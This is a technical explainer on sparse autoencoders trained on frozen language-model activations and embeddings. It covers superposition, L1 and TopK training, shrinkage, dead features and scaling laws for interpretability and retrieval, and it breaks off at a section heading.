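# Sparse autoencoders on frozen model activations: from interpretability to embedding compression and retrieval

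## What activations and embeddings are, and why they are hard to read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector from a larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction, together with the hidden unit that switches it on, is called a feature. SAEs have two main uses. The first is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Researchers use the features to describe what the larger network represents at the point where the vector was taken, because many features match concepts people can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The second is search, where engineers use nearly the same network to shorten or index the vectors that represent documents.

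An SAE can compress an embedding even though its code can be many times longer than the embedding. The code saves space only because almost every entry is zero, so a computer need store only the positions and values of the rest. Autoencoders built for compression normally have a narrow middle layer instead, which gives a code with far fewer numbers than the input, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

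### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the output of one of the MLP's neurons. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one point in this process, usually for one token.

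Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. If x₀ is a token's starting vector and xⱼ its vector after layer j, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

xⱼ = x₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attentionⱼ + MLPⱼ),

where each term is the output of that part at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Its length d stays the same from the bottom of the model to the top. It is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones.

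The additive structure makes the stream convenient to analyse, but its individual numbers mean little. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match could change every coordinate of every vector without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the 37th number in a residual-stream vector to stand for anything in particular. The stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

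### How a whole text becomes one vector

A transformer produces one vector per token, but a search engine needs one vector per document, called its embedding. Pooling turns the token vectors into that embedding. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) compares the common methods: averaging the final vectors of all the tokens, taking the last token's vector, or appending a special end-of-text token and taking its vector. Using the last token makes sense in models that process text from left to right, because only its vector can reflect the whole text. Some embedding models change the attention instead. LLM2Vec, for example, lets every token attend in both directions and then averages the vectors, according to *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025).

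To compare two embeddings u and v, one multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, which gives the dot product u·v. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. If every embedding has length 1, the dot product and the cosine are the same number. Nearest-neighbour search embeds the user's query and returns the documents whose embeddings have the highest similarity to it. Done exactly, this takes about N × d multiplications for N documents of d numbers each, so large systems usually settle for approximate methods that look at only part of the collection and occasionally miss a neighbour.

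Learning to predict the next token gives a model no direct reason to place a question near its answer. Developers of embedding models add that property with a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to non-matching ones. The usual choice is InfoNCE, which comes from van den Oord and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, with cosine similarity as the score, it reads

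L = −log [ exp(cos(q, p₀)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(q, pᵢ)/τ) ], with i running from 0 to m.

For text search, q is the embedding of a query, p₀ that of a passage that answers it, and p₁ to pₘ those of passages that do not. The fraction is the probability that a classifier choosing among the m + 1 passages would give to the right one, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. The temperature τ controls how sharply the classifier discriminates between passages. Suppose the right passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the query and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.1. At τ = 1, the right passage gets a probability of 0.43 and the loss is 0.84. At τ = 0.1, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, nearly all of it from the wrong passage at 0.6. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on near misses, the wrong passages most similar to the query. Developers also select near misses,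 or "hard negatives", for training. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) describes a standard recipe that uses them alongside passages that belong to other queries in the same training batch.

Retrieval benchmarks often score the resulting rankings with nDCG@10. This metric divides the relevance of each of the first ten results by log₂(rank + 1), so that a relevant document counts for less the lower it appears, and then adds up these values. Dividing the sum by the highest possible sum for the query gives a score between 0, when none of the top ten is relevant, and 1, when the ranking is ideal.

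InfoNCE depends on embeddings only through their cosines, which don't change when the whole space is rotated. Training therefore shapes the angles between embeddings without requiring any single coordinate to have a particular meaning. In this respect, an embedding is as hard to read as a residual-stream vector. If two documents have a cosine of 0.8, a person cannot tell which shared topic produced it by looking at the 1,000 or 4,000 numbers in each embedding.

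### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

The neurons inside an MLP ought to be easier to read than the coordinates of the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Some neurons do have a clear meaning, such as those in image models that respond to curves of a particular orientation. But many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to two concepts and changing its value affects the model's behaviour on both.

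One explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) sets it out in detail. The hypothesis assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction, and the concept's strength as the distance along it. If all the directions were orthogonal (at right angles), a dot product with any one of them would measure its concept exactly, with no contribution from the others. A d-dimensional space has room for only d orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with d, for any fixed small tolerance on the cosine. Concepts stored in nearly orthogonal directions interfere with each other, because each active concept slightly changes the dot products for many others. When few concepts are active at once, this interference stays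 small, and a nonlinear function that sets small or negative values to zero can remove it.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a plane. Red lies along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart and each pair has a cosine of −1/2. Pure red sits at (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves only red. Red and green together land on (1/2, √3/2), where the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the same step finds the right two colours but at half their strength. When all three colours are active, the method can fail because different colours can share a point. White lands on the origin, as black does, and a salmon pink, which contains some of all three, shares a point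 with a dark red. As long as at most two colours are active, each point in the plane stands for only one colour.

The same trade-off holds in higher dimensions. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest cosine between any two, ignoring sign, is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For the three colours, this bound is exactly 1/2. When n is much larger than d, it is about 1/√d, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many concepts can be active before a simple readout, a dot product followed by a threshold, starts to misidentify which ones are active. If the active concepts are chosen at random and the directions are spread out well enough, this number can grow as d/log n, which is almost in proportion to d. If an adversary chooses the worst combination, it grows only as √d, even for the best arrangements of directions.

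To test whether trained networks actually use superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. So ordinary training does produce superposition in a toy network when the data are sparse enough. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

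Researchers still disagree about whether networks hold more concepts than neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write of "ample evidence" that they do. Barez and colleagues say this remains a hypothesis for large language models. They argue that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can appear even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own. They add that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Cammarata, in the informal research essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the classic examples to ordinary, mostly fixable faults in early image models. The practical case for SAEs requires only that activations be close to sums of a few directions from a larger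 set, whether or not the network "stores" those directions in any deeper sense. Compression does not require even that much, provided the rebuilt vectors preserve the similarities that search depends on.

### Sparse coding before 2023

Researchers were looking for such sets of directions long before language models existed. Sparse coding represents a vector x as x ≈ Wz, where W is a dictionary whose entries (its columns) are the directions, and z is a code with few non-zero values. Barez and colleagues trace two lines of work on this problem. In signal processing, Mallat and Zhang (1993) started with a given dictionary that had more entries than dimensions and used matching pursuit to build a signal from a few of them. Matching pursuit picks the entry with the largest dot product with the signal, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. In neuroscience, Olshausen and Field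 (1996, 1997) learned the dictionary itself from patches of natural photographs. The learned entries looked like short edges at various positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

These methods were slow because they ran a new search for every vector and then needed heavy computation to update the dictionary. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) replaced the search with a single step. Their network computes Wᵀx + b, keeps the k largest values, sets the others to zero to get z, and rebuilds the input as Wz + b′. Training adjusts W only to reduce the reconstruction error. They proved that this step finds the correct entries if the k active entries are equally strong and kμ is at most 1/2, where μ is the largest cosine between any two columns of W. In 4,096 dimensions, with a dictionary many times larger than that, μ is at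 least about 1/64, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active entries. Like the √d above, this is a worst-case bound, and the method can handle many more active entries on typical inputs. When Makhzani and Frey trained on images of handwritten digits with k as low as 15, the same few hidden units were always among the k largest early on, and the rest stopped learning, which is still a problem for SAEs. They addressed it by starting at k = 100 and lowering k gradually over the first half of training.

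In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun and colleagues proposed that a transformer's vector for a word in context is a sparse sum of elementary "transformer factors". They used an older iterative method to learn one dictionary for the vectors of several layers, and interpreted each factor by looking at the inputs that activated it most. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge returned to the autoencoder in an interim report. They generated artificial data from known directions, trained an autoencoder with a penalty on the size of its code, and found that it could recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and applied the method to real models.

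### What it means for the model to be frozen

In all of this work on transformers, the model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the dictionary or the SAE trains on its vectors. This saves compute, because researchers can run the model once over a body of text, save the activations, and train as many SAEs on them as they like, with different sizes and degrees of sparsity. For one set of experiments, Cunningham and colleagues took about 7 million activations from Pythia-410M, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Owners of search engines often already store their documents' embeddings in a database. They can train an SAE on those even if the embedding model belongs to another company that never releases its weights.

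Freezing the model also leaves its behaviour unchanged. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative that trains networks with sparse weights or activations from the start to make them readable, but this produces a different network from the one people already use. An SAE affects the original model only if someone feeds the SAE's output back into it, as researchers do to test what a feature does. In search, the old embeddings stay valid alongside the new codes. However, an SAE can only re-express what the frozen vectors contain. If an embedding model places two kinds of document at the same point, no SAE trained on its output can separate them.

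## Training a sparse autoencoder on stored activations

Cunningham and colleagues ran a language model, Pythia-70M or the larger Pythia-410M, over text from the Pile, a large public collection. They saved each token's activation at one layer, usually from the residual stream and sometimes from inside an MLP. They then trained the SAE on 5 to 50 million of these vectors, making one to three passes with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. A run took less than an hour on one A40 data-centre GPU, though larger dictionaries took longer to converge.

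### The network and its loss

For a stored vector x of d numbers, the SAE computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Here M is a matrix with n rows and d columns, b is a list of n biases, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row i of M is fᵢ, the direction of feature i. The first line takes the dot product of x with each direction, adds the corresponding bias and applies ReLU to get the code c. The second line rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its value in the code. The dictionary size is n = Rd, where R is a chosen ratio. Cunningham and colleagues tried ratios from 0.5 to 8. At R = 2, an SAE for Pythia-70M's 512-number vectors has 1,024 features.

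Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, α times the sum of the absolute values in the code. Since ReLU leaves no negative values, this equals α times the sum of the code's values. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild most vectors from hundreds of small contributions, and nothing in the loss would favour using fewer.

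The goal is to limit the number of active features, but gradient descent cannot minimize this number directly, because lowering a code value from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count unchanged. The L1 penalty falls with every such step. Its slope is the same at 0.01 as at 5, so it keeps pulling small values down until they reach zero. A penalty on the squares of the values would weaken near zero and leave many tiny non-zero entries.

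The matrix M appears in both lines, an arrangement called tied weights. Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be about the same as the direction that adds it back. Tying also halves the memory needed for the weights, leaving about 524,000 to store in the example above, and the researcher doesn't have to choose which of two directions to interpret. They found that tying did not reduce performance on the residual stream but reduced it somewhat on MLP activations.

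They also kept every row of M at length 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why this matters in an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights. Without the constraint, halving every value in the code and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty while leaving the reconstruction and the set of active features unchanged. Training could repeat this indefinitely without making the code any sparser. Tied weights make this harder, since a longer row also makes the feature respond more strongly, but a more negative bias can offset that for inputs of typical strength.

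### A worked example with three directions

The three colour directions from the previous section, 120 degrees apart, make a dictionary small enough to follow by hand. Call red f₁, green f₂ and blue f₃. With all biases at zero, the SAE gives these results:

| Input | Mx | Code c | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8f₁ | (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8f₁ | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ | 0.25 |
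| f₁ + f₂ + f₃ | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

As with the colours, the SAE recovers a single active feature exactly but recovers two at half strength, so the rebuilt vector for the pair is half as long as it should be. A bias of 0.5 on every feature would fix the pair, but an input of f₁ alone would then produce a code value of 1.5. No single bias works for both inputs, so the SAE works well only if pairs are rare. The last row shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct code, because the three directions cancel and the error is zero even though the code misses every feature in the input.

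Real activations have far more dimensions. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in absolute value, so one active feature of strength 1 barely disturbs another. Fifty active features together produce a disturbance of about 0.04 × √50, or 0.3, because their contributions partly cancel. That would still be enough to switch on many features unrelated to the input. A negative bias prevents this by setting a threshold that the dot product must exceed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the biases in their trained SAEs are, in practice, always negative.

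### How the L1 penalty distorts the code

The penalty that turns off unwanted features also lowers the values of the wanted ones. Take a single feature of length 1 that is present with true strength a, and let c be its value in the code. The loss is

(a − c)² + αc.

Its derivative with respect to c is −2(a − c) + α, which is zero at

c = a − α/2.

If a is less than α/2, the best allowed value is c = 0. Otherwise, the SAE subtracts the same amount, α/2, from every feature. With α = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9, one of strength 0.3 comes out at 0.2, a loss of a third, and one of strength 0.1 comes out at 0. This effect is called shrinkage, and it also occurs in the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

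The size of the effect depends on whether the squared error is summed or averaged over the d coordinates, and papers differ on this. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, average it, which makes the subtraction αd/2. Cunningham and colleagues sum it in their formula and set α at 0.00086 for the residual stream. In 512 dimensions, that α would subtract 0.0004 under a summed error and 0.22 under an averaged one. Penalty coefficients from two papers are therefore comparable only if both define the error in the same way.

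Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M. In all but the last layer, the rebuilt vectors were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. They then removed the sparsity penalty, froze the encoder so that the same features stayed active, and trained one scaling factor per feature. This lowered the squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage that the SAE did to the language model's predictions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

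Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, obtained a much larger repair in a toy network whose true features are known. Bal kept the same features active and re-optimised only their values, which raised those values by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap. The same step changed the values by only 0.05% in an SAE with no penalty.

So shrinkage accounts for most of the gap in the toy case but, judging by the repairs so far, less than half of it in Pythia-70M. Part of the difference may come from the repair itself. If shrinkage subtracts 0.1 from values of 1 and 0.5, restoring them takes factors of 1.11 and 1.25, so a single scaling factor cannot correct both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that the penalty can leave the encoder and decoder with worse directions, which rescaling cannot correct. The one-feature calculation is also incomplete. It predicts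 that a feature's frequency should not affect shrinkage, because frequency multiplies both terms of the loss equally, but Wright and Sharkey found that frequent features needed more scaling up than rare ones.

The L1 penalty also favors representing a direction with one aligned feature over splitting it between two, a benefit that became clear only recently. In the middle layers of many language models, a few coordinates take huge values at certain tokens, so 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can exactly reconstruct one unit of length along that direction with one aligned feature at strength 1, or with two features at 60 degrees on either side of it, each at strength 1. The L1 penalty is twice as high for the pair. A training method that limits only the number of active features, such as TopK, does not favor the single feature as long as the limit allows both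 features in the pair.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs from several random starting points and ranked the features by how much deleting each one raised the language model's loss. They then checked whether the top 50 had a close match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in another run. For SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, trained on eight language models, 95% to 100% of these features had a match. For TopK SAEs, the figure ranged from 5.5% to 90%. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised it from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. The L1 penalty therefore makes the most important features more reproducible across runs, although it makes feature strengths less accurate.

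### How much the reconstruction loses

Squared error is easy to compute but can make an SAE's reconstructions look better than they are when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance. The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction nearly perfectly but failed to explain 33% of the variance in all the other directions, where most of the distinctions between inputs presumably lie.

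A more demanding test is to put the rebuilt vectors back into the language model and measure how well it still predicts text. Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, replacing each activation with its reconstruction and letting the remaining layers run as usual. Perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The increase is large, equivalent to about 0.47 nats of cross-entropy loss. The later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so none of them had access to the information the SAE failed to rebuild.

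A smaller α reduces this damage by letting more features stay active. Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs of a particular correct value, such as a bend in the curve where extra active features suddenly stop improving accuracy, but found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy at every setting. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, and said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

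On artificial data, by contrast, the SAE in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, recovered the known directions for penalties from roughly 0.03 to 0.3. The reconstruction error stayed almost flat within that range and jumped at higher penalties. Data that are sums of a fixed set of directions can therefore produce the kind of landmark that was missing in Pythia. However, its absence is only weak evidence against such a set in language models. By the shrinkage formula, weak features drop out at a lower α than strong ones, so a wide spread of strengths would also smooth out the curve.

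Minimising the reconstruction error is not a good way to choose α either. Bal trained L1 SAEs with 128 features on the toy network's eight-dimensional activations, which represent 22 known features well, and the SAE with the lowest error matched the fewest known features. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.003 to 0.1 cut the average number of active features from 14.7 to 4.4 and made the reconstruction error more than four times as large, but it also raised the share of known features with a close match in the dictionary from 15% to 77%. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers choose α by indirect signs. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, counted how many features remained in use, meaning that they activated more than ten times in 10 million vectors.

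For the residual stream, a dictionary trained with a suitable sparsity penalty α could be at least four times as large as the activation before features began to die. Features died much more readily in dictionaries trained on MLP activations, except in early layers. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as the MLP had neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough for the researchers to interpret them automatically, which left fewer usable features than neurons. Many features died even with α at zero, so the penalty cannot be the whole cause. Cunningham and colleagues point to the MLP's nonlinear function, which confines the activations to a small part of the space. A feature that points away from that part never gets a positive input, so ReLU passes back no gradient to change the feature's direction.

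### Separate weights for the encoder and decoder

Nineteen days after Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper, researchers at Anthropic published a similar method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They worked on the MLP activations that had caused the most trouble, but in a one-layer transformer with only 512 MLP neurons. They had first tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms. They chose an SAE partly because it could handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that the classic algorithms were "too strong" and might find features that the language model itself could not use. An SAE's encoder is a matrix followed by ReLU, much like an MLP, so the features it can detect are closer to those the model can use.

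They also trained on at least 160 times as many vectors as Cunningham and colleagues. They took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activation vectors. They used just over 8 billion of these, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each, without repeating any. They chose this scale because the features looked sharper and easier to interpret with more data, which they describe as a subjective impression.

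Their SAE computes

c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec c + b_dec

and its loss again combines squared error with an L1 penalty. The vector b_dec is new. Training starts it at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and the features then describe how each activation differs from a typical one. In the design of Cunningham and colleagues, the features themselves have to supply whatever all activations share. Bricken and colleagues found in toy problems that the SAE failed to recover the right features without this bias.

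The larger change is that W_enc and W_dec are separate matrices. When features have similar decoder directions, detecting a feature and reconstructing it call for different vectors. Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.9 and the input is exactly the first. With tied weights and no bias, the code is (1, 0.9), as if both features were present. If each encoder vector is instead orthogonal to the other feature's decoder direction, the code can be (1, 0), but each encoder vector then has a cosine of only 0.44 with its own decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three features for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The features had similar decoder directions, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine of 0.5 between the encoder and decoder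 vectors of the same feature. Cunningham and colleagues themselves noticed that separate matrices kept more features alive on MLP layers.

Bricken and colleagues refined Cunningham and colleagues' method of holding the decoder directions at length 1. Resetting the lengths after each step undoes part of Adam's update, so before each step they removed the part of the gradient that would change the lengths. This reduced the loss slightly. During training, they also reset dead features to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly.

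The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. This is a much smaller share of dead features than Cunningham and colleagues had on MLP layers, but the language model, the amount of data and the definition of a dead feature all differ. Bricken and colleagues say that they added their changes at different times and did not test each one rigorously, so these results don't show how much the separate encoder and decoder matrices contributed.

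To measure reconstruction, they compared the language model's loss with its real MLP activations, with the SAE's reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero. The 4,096-feature SAE preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit, and their largest SAE, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%. They consider such percentages overestimates, because a model with its MLP deleted is an especially poor baseline. The largest SAE is also very large relative to the MLP, with as many features as the MLP has weights. Both of these 2023 designs rely on the L1 penalty and so underestimate the strength of active features. Peng and colleagues describe TopK, which needs no such penalty, as a common choice in more recent work.

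## Fixing the number of active features, and scaling up

The L1 penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and fixed the number directly. Their paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived a rule, now usually called TopK, that Makhzani and Frey had applied to images of digits. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an open model whose activations have 768 numbers, and on a series of models that share GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. They took the activations from three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models, where they expected many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

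### The TopK rule

Gao and colleagues first subtract from each activation the mean of its own numbers and scale the result to length 1. The SAE then computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

where z is the code and b_pre has the same role as b_dec in the design of Bricken and colleagues. If the dot products come out at 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and k is 2, TopK keeps the first two and the code is (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0). The loss is the squared error alone:

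L = ‖x − x̂‖².

Because the SAE can use only k features, it cannot rebuild a vector from hundreds of small contributions. The loss therefore needs no L1 penalty, which would pull the 0.9 and the 0.7 towards zero.

The TopK rule also reduces tuning, because a researcher who wants 32 active features can set k to 32. With an L1 penalty, the researcher has to train SAEs with several penalty coefficients and see which one comes closest. For their L1 baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried five coefficients and four learning rates, and they still had to interpolate between the results to compare designs at the same sparsity.

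To check for shrinkage, they kept each SAE's choice of active features and re-optimised only the values. The values rose on average in the L1 SAEs, but changed less and showed no such bias in the TopK SAEs. This correction closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so the rest of TopK's advantage must come from the features it learns or selects. With 32,768 features on GPT-2 small, TopK reached a lower error than L1 at the same sparsity and about the same error as Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. TopK's lead over L1 grew with the size of the dictionary. However, TopK SAEs lack the reproducibility across training runs that Delisle and Tan found in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

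### Why features die, and two remedies

A TopK SAE updates only the k features it selects for each input, because the others add nothing to the reconstruction x̂ and a small change in their encoder directions leaves the loss unchanged. The selected features move closer to the inputs, which makes them more likely to be selected again.

Larger dictionaries make this worse. With 16.8 million features and k = 32, the average feature would be active on one token in about 524,000. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments. At that batch size, most of these features would get no gradient from the main loss at a typical step.

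They counted a feature as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. In their tests on GPT-2 small with a 2-million-feature SAE, up to 90% of the features died when no remedies were used. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude 3 Sonnet, where only 12 million of the 34 million features in its largest SAE were still alive. Dead features waste computation, and they also raise the error because they shrink the SAE's effective dictionary.

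The first remedy is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature begins by detecting the same direction that it adds to the output. If the two directions were random and independent, a selected feature would at first add something nearly unrelated to the input, and training would push its value down. Cunningham and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder tied throughout training, whereas Gao and colleagues tied them only at the start.

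The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, which they call AuxK. After the SAE has rebuilt x, some error e = x − x̂ remains. AuxK takes the dead features with the largest values for this input, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

with α usually 1/32. In the second term dead features compete only with one another, so some of them receive a gradient at every step. The gradient moves them towards whatever the live features have missed. Once a feature has moved far enough to enter the top k on some input, it is no longer dead. Since the encoder has already computed the values, AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

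With both remedies, 7% of the features were dead in the largest SAE, which had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The 90% and the 7% come from different language models, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of the remedies' effect. But the GPT-4 SAE was eight times as large as the other, which should have made the problem harder. In the tests on GPT-2 small, either remedy alone made the number of dead features fall during training, after an early spike.

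Not every SAE needs the auxiliary loss. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. They left out AuxK because dead features were rarely a problem, but they kept the transposed start and lowered k gradually over the first tenth of training.

### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues report a normalised error, which is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 is no better than the mean. For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations, they fitted this formula, in which n is the dictionary size and log is the natural logarithm:

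L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. (This α is unrelated to the weight of the auxiliary loss.)

Take k = 32 and n = 131,072, whose logarithms are 3.47 and 11.78. The first exponent is

−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47 − 0.017 × 11.78 − 0.042 × 3.47 × 11.78 = −1.51,

and exp(−1.51) is 0.22. The second exponent is −1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47 = −1.61, which gives 0.20. The predicted error is therefore about 0.42. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

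| | n = 131,072 | n = 16.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
| k = 128 | 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34 | 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues did not have the compute to train their 16-million-feature SAE to convergence, so they left it out of the fit.

Doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. The effect grows with k because γ is negative. Extra active features reduce the error much faster than extra dictionary entries do. In the smaller dictionary, going from 32 to 128 active features lowers the predicted error as much as making the dictionary about 19 times larger.

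Large dictionaries also take a lot of computation to train. The number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 activations grew roughly as n^0.65, so 128 times as many features need about 23 times as many tokens. The decoder takes little computation because it handles only the k active features, and Gao and colleagues wrote special GPU code to exploit this. But the encoder still has to compute all n dot products for every token, so moving from the left column of the table to the right takes about 128 × 23, or 3,000, times as much computation. Gao and colleagues add that the exponent of 0.65 cannot hold forever, because the number of tokens each feature learns from would shrink towards zero.

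The law applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial with as many active features as dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the trends bent noticeably at k = 512, where many of the features were active on a large share of tokens.

### The error that more features do not remove

The second term of the law depends on k but not on n, so with 32 active features the fitted error never falls below 0.20, however large the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues did not expect such a term, because a large enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. They included it because the fit was substantially worse without it.

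They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured part may be close to random noise. They tested SAEs on noise by training them on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors. The error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the dictionary size, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. At these rates, making the dictionary 128 times larger lowers the error by 18% for the noise and 72% for GPT-2 small. The error from a noisy component would therefore look almost constant over the range of sizes that anyone has trained, even though it would still be falling. They present this as a hypothesis and say that they do not fully understand the term.

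An SAE of a given size tends to reconstruct activations less accurately when the language model is larger. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k fixed at 32 on increasingly large models from the GPT-4 series. The larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary size helped less. A more capable model plausibly represents more concepts, and more of them at once, but the SAE can still use only 32 features per token.

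### How much of GPT-4 the largest SAE preserved

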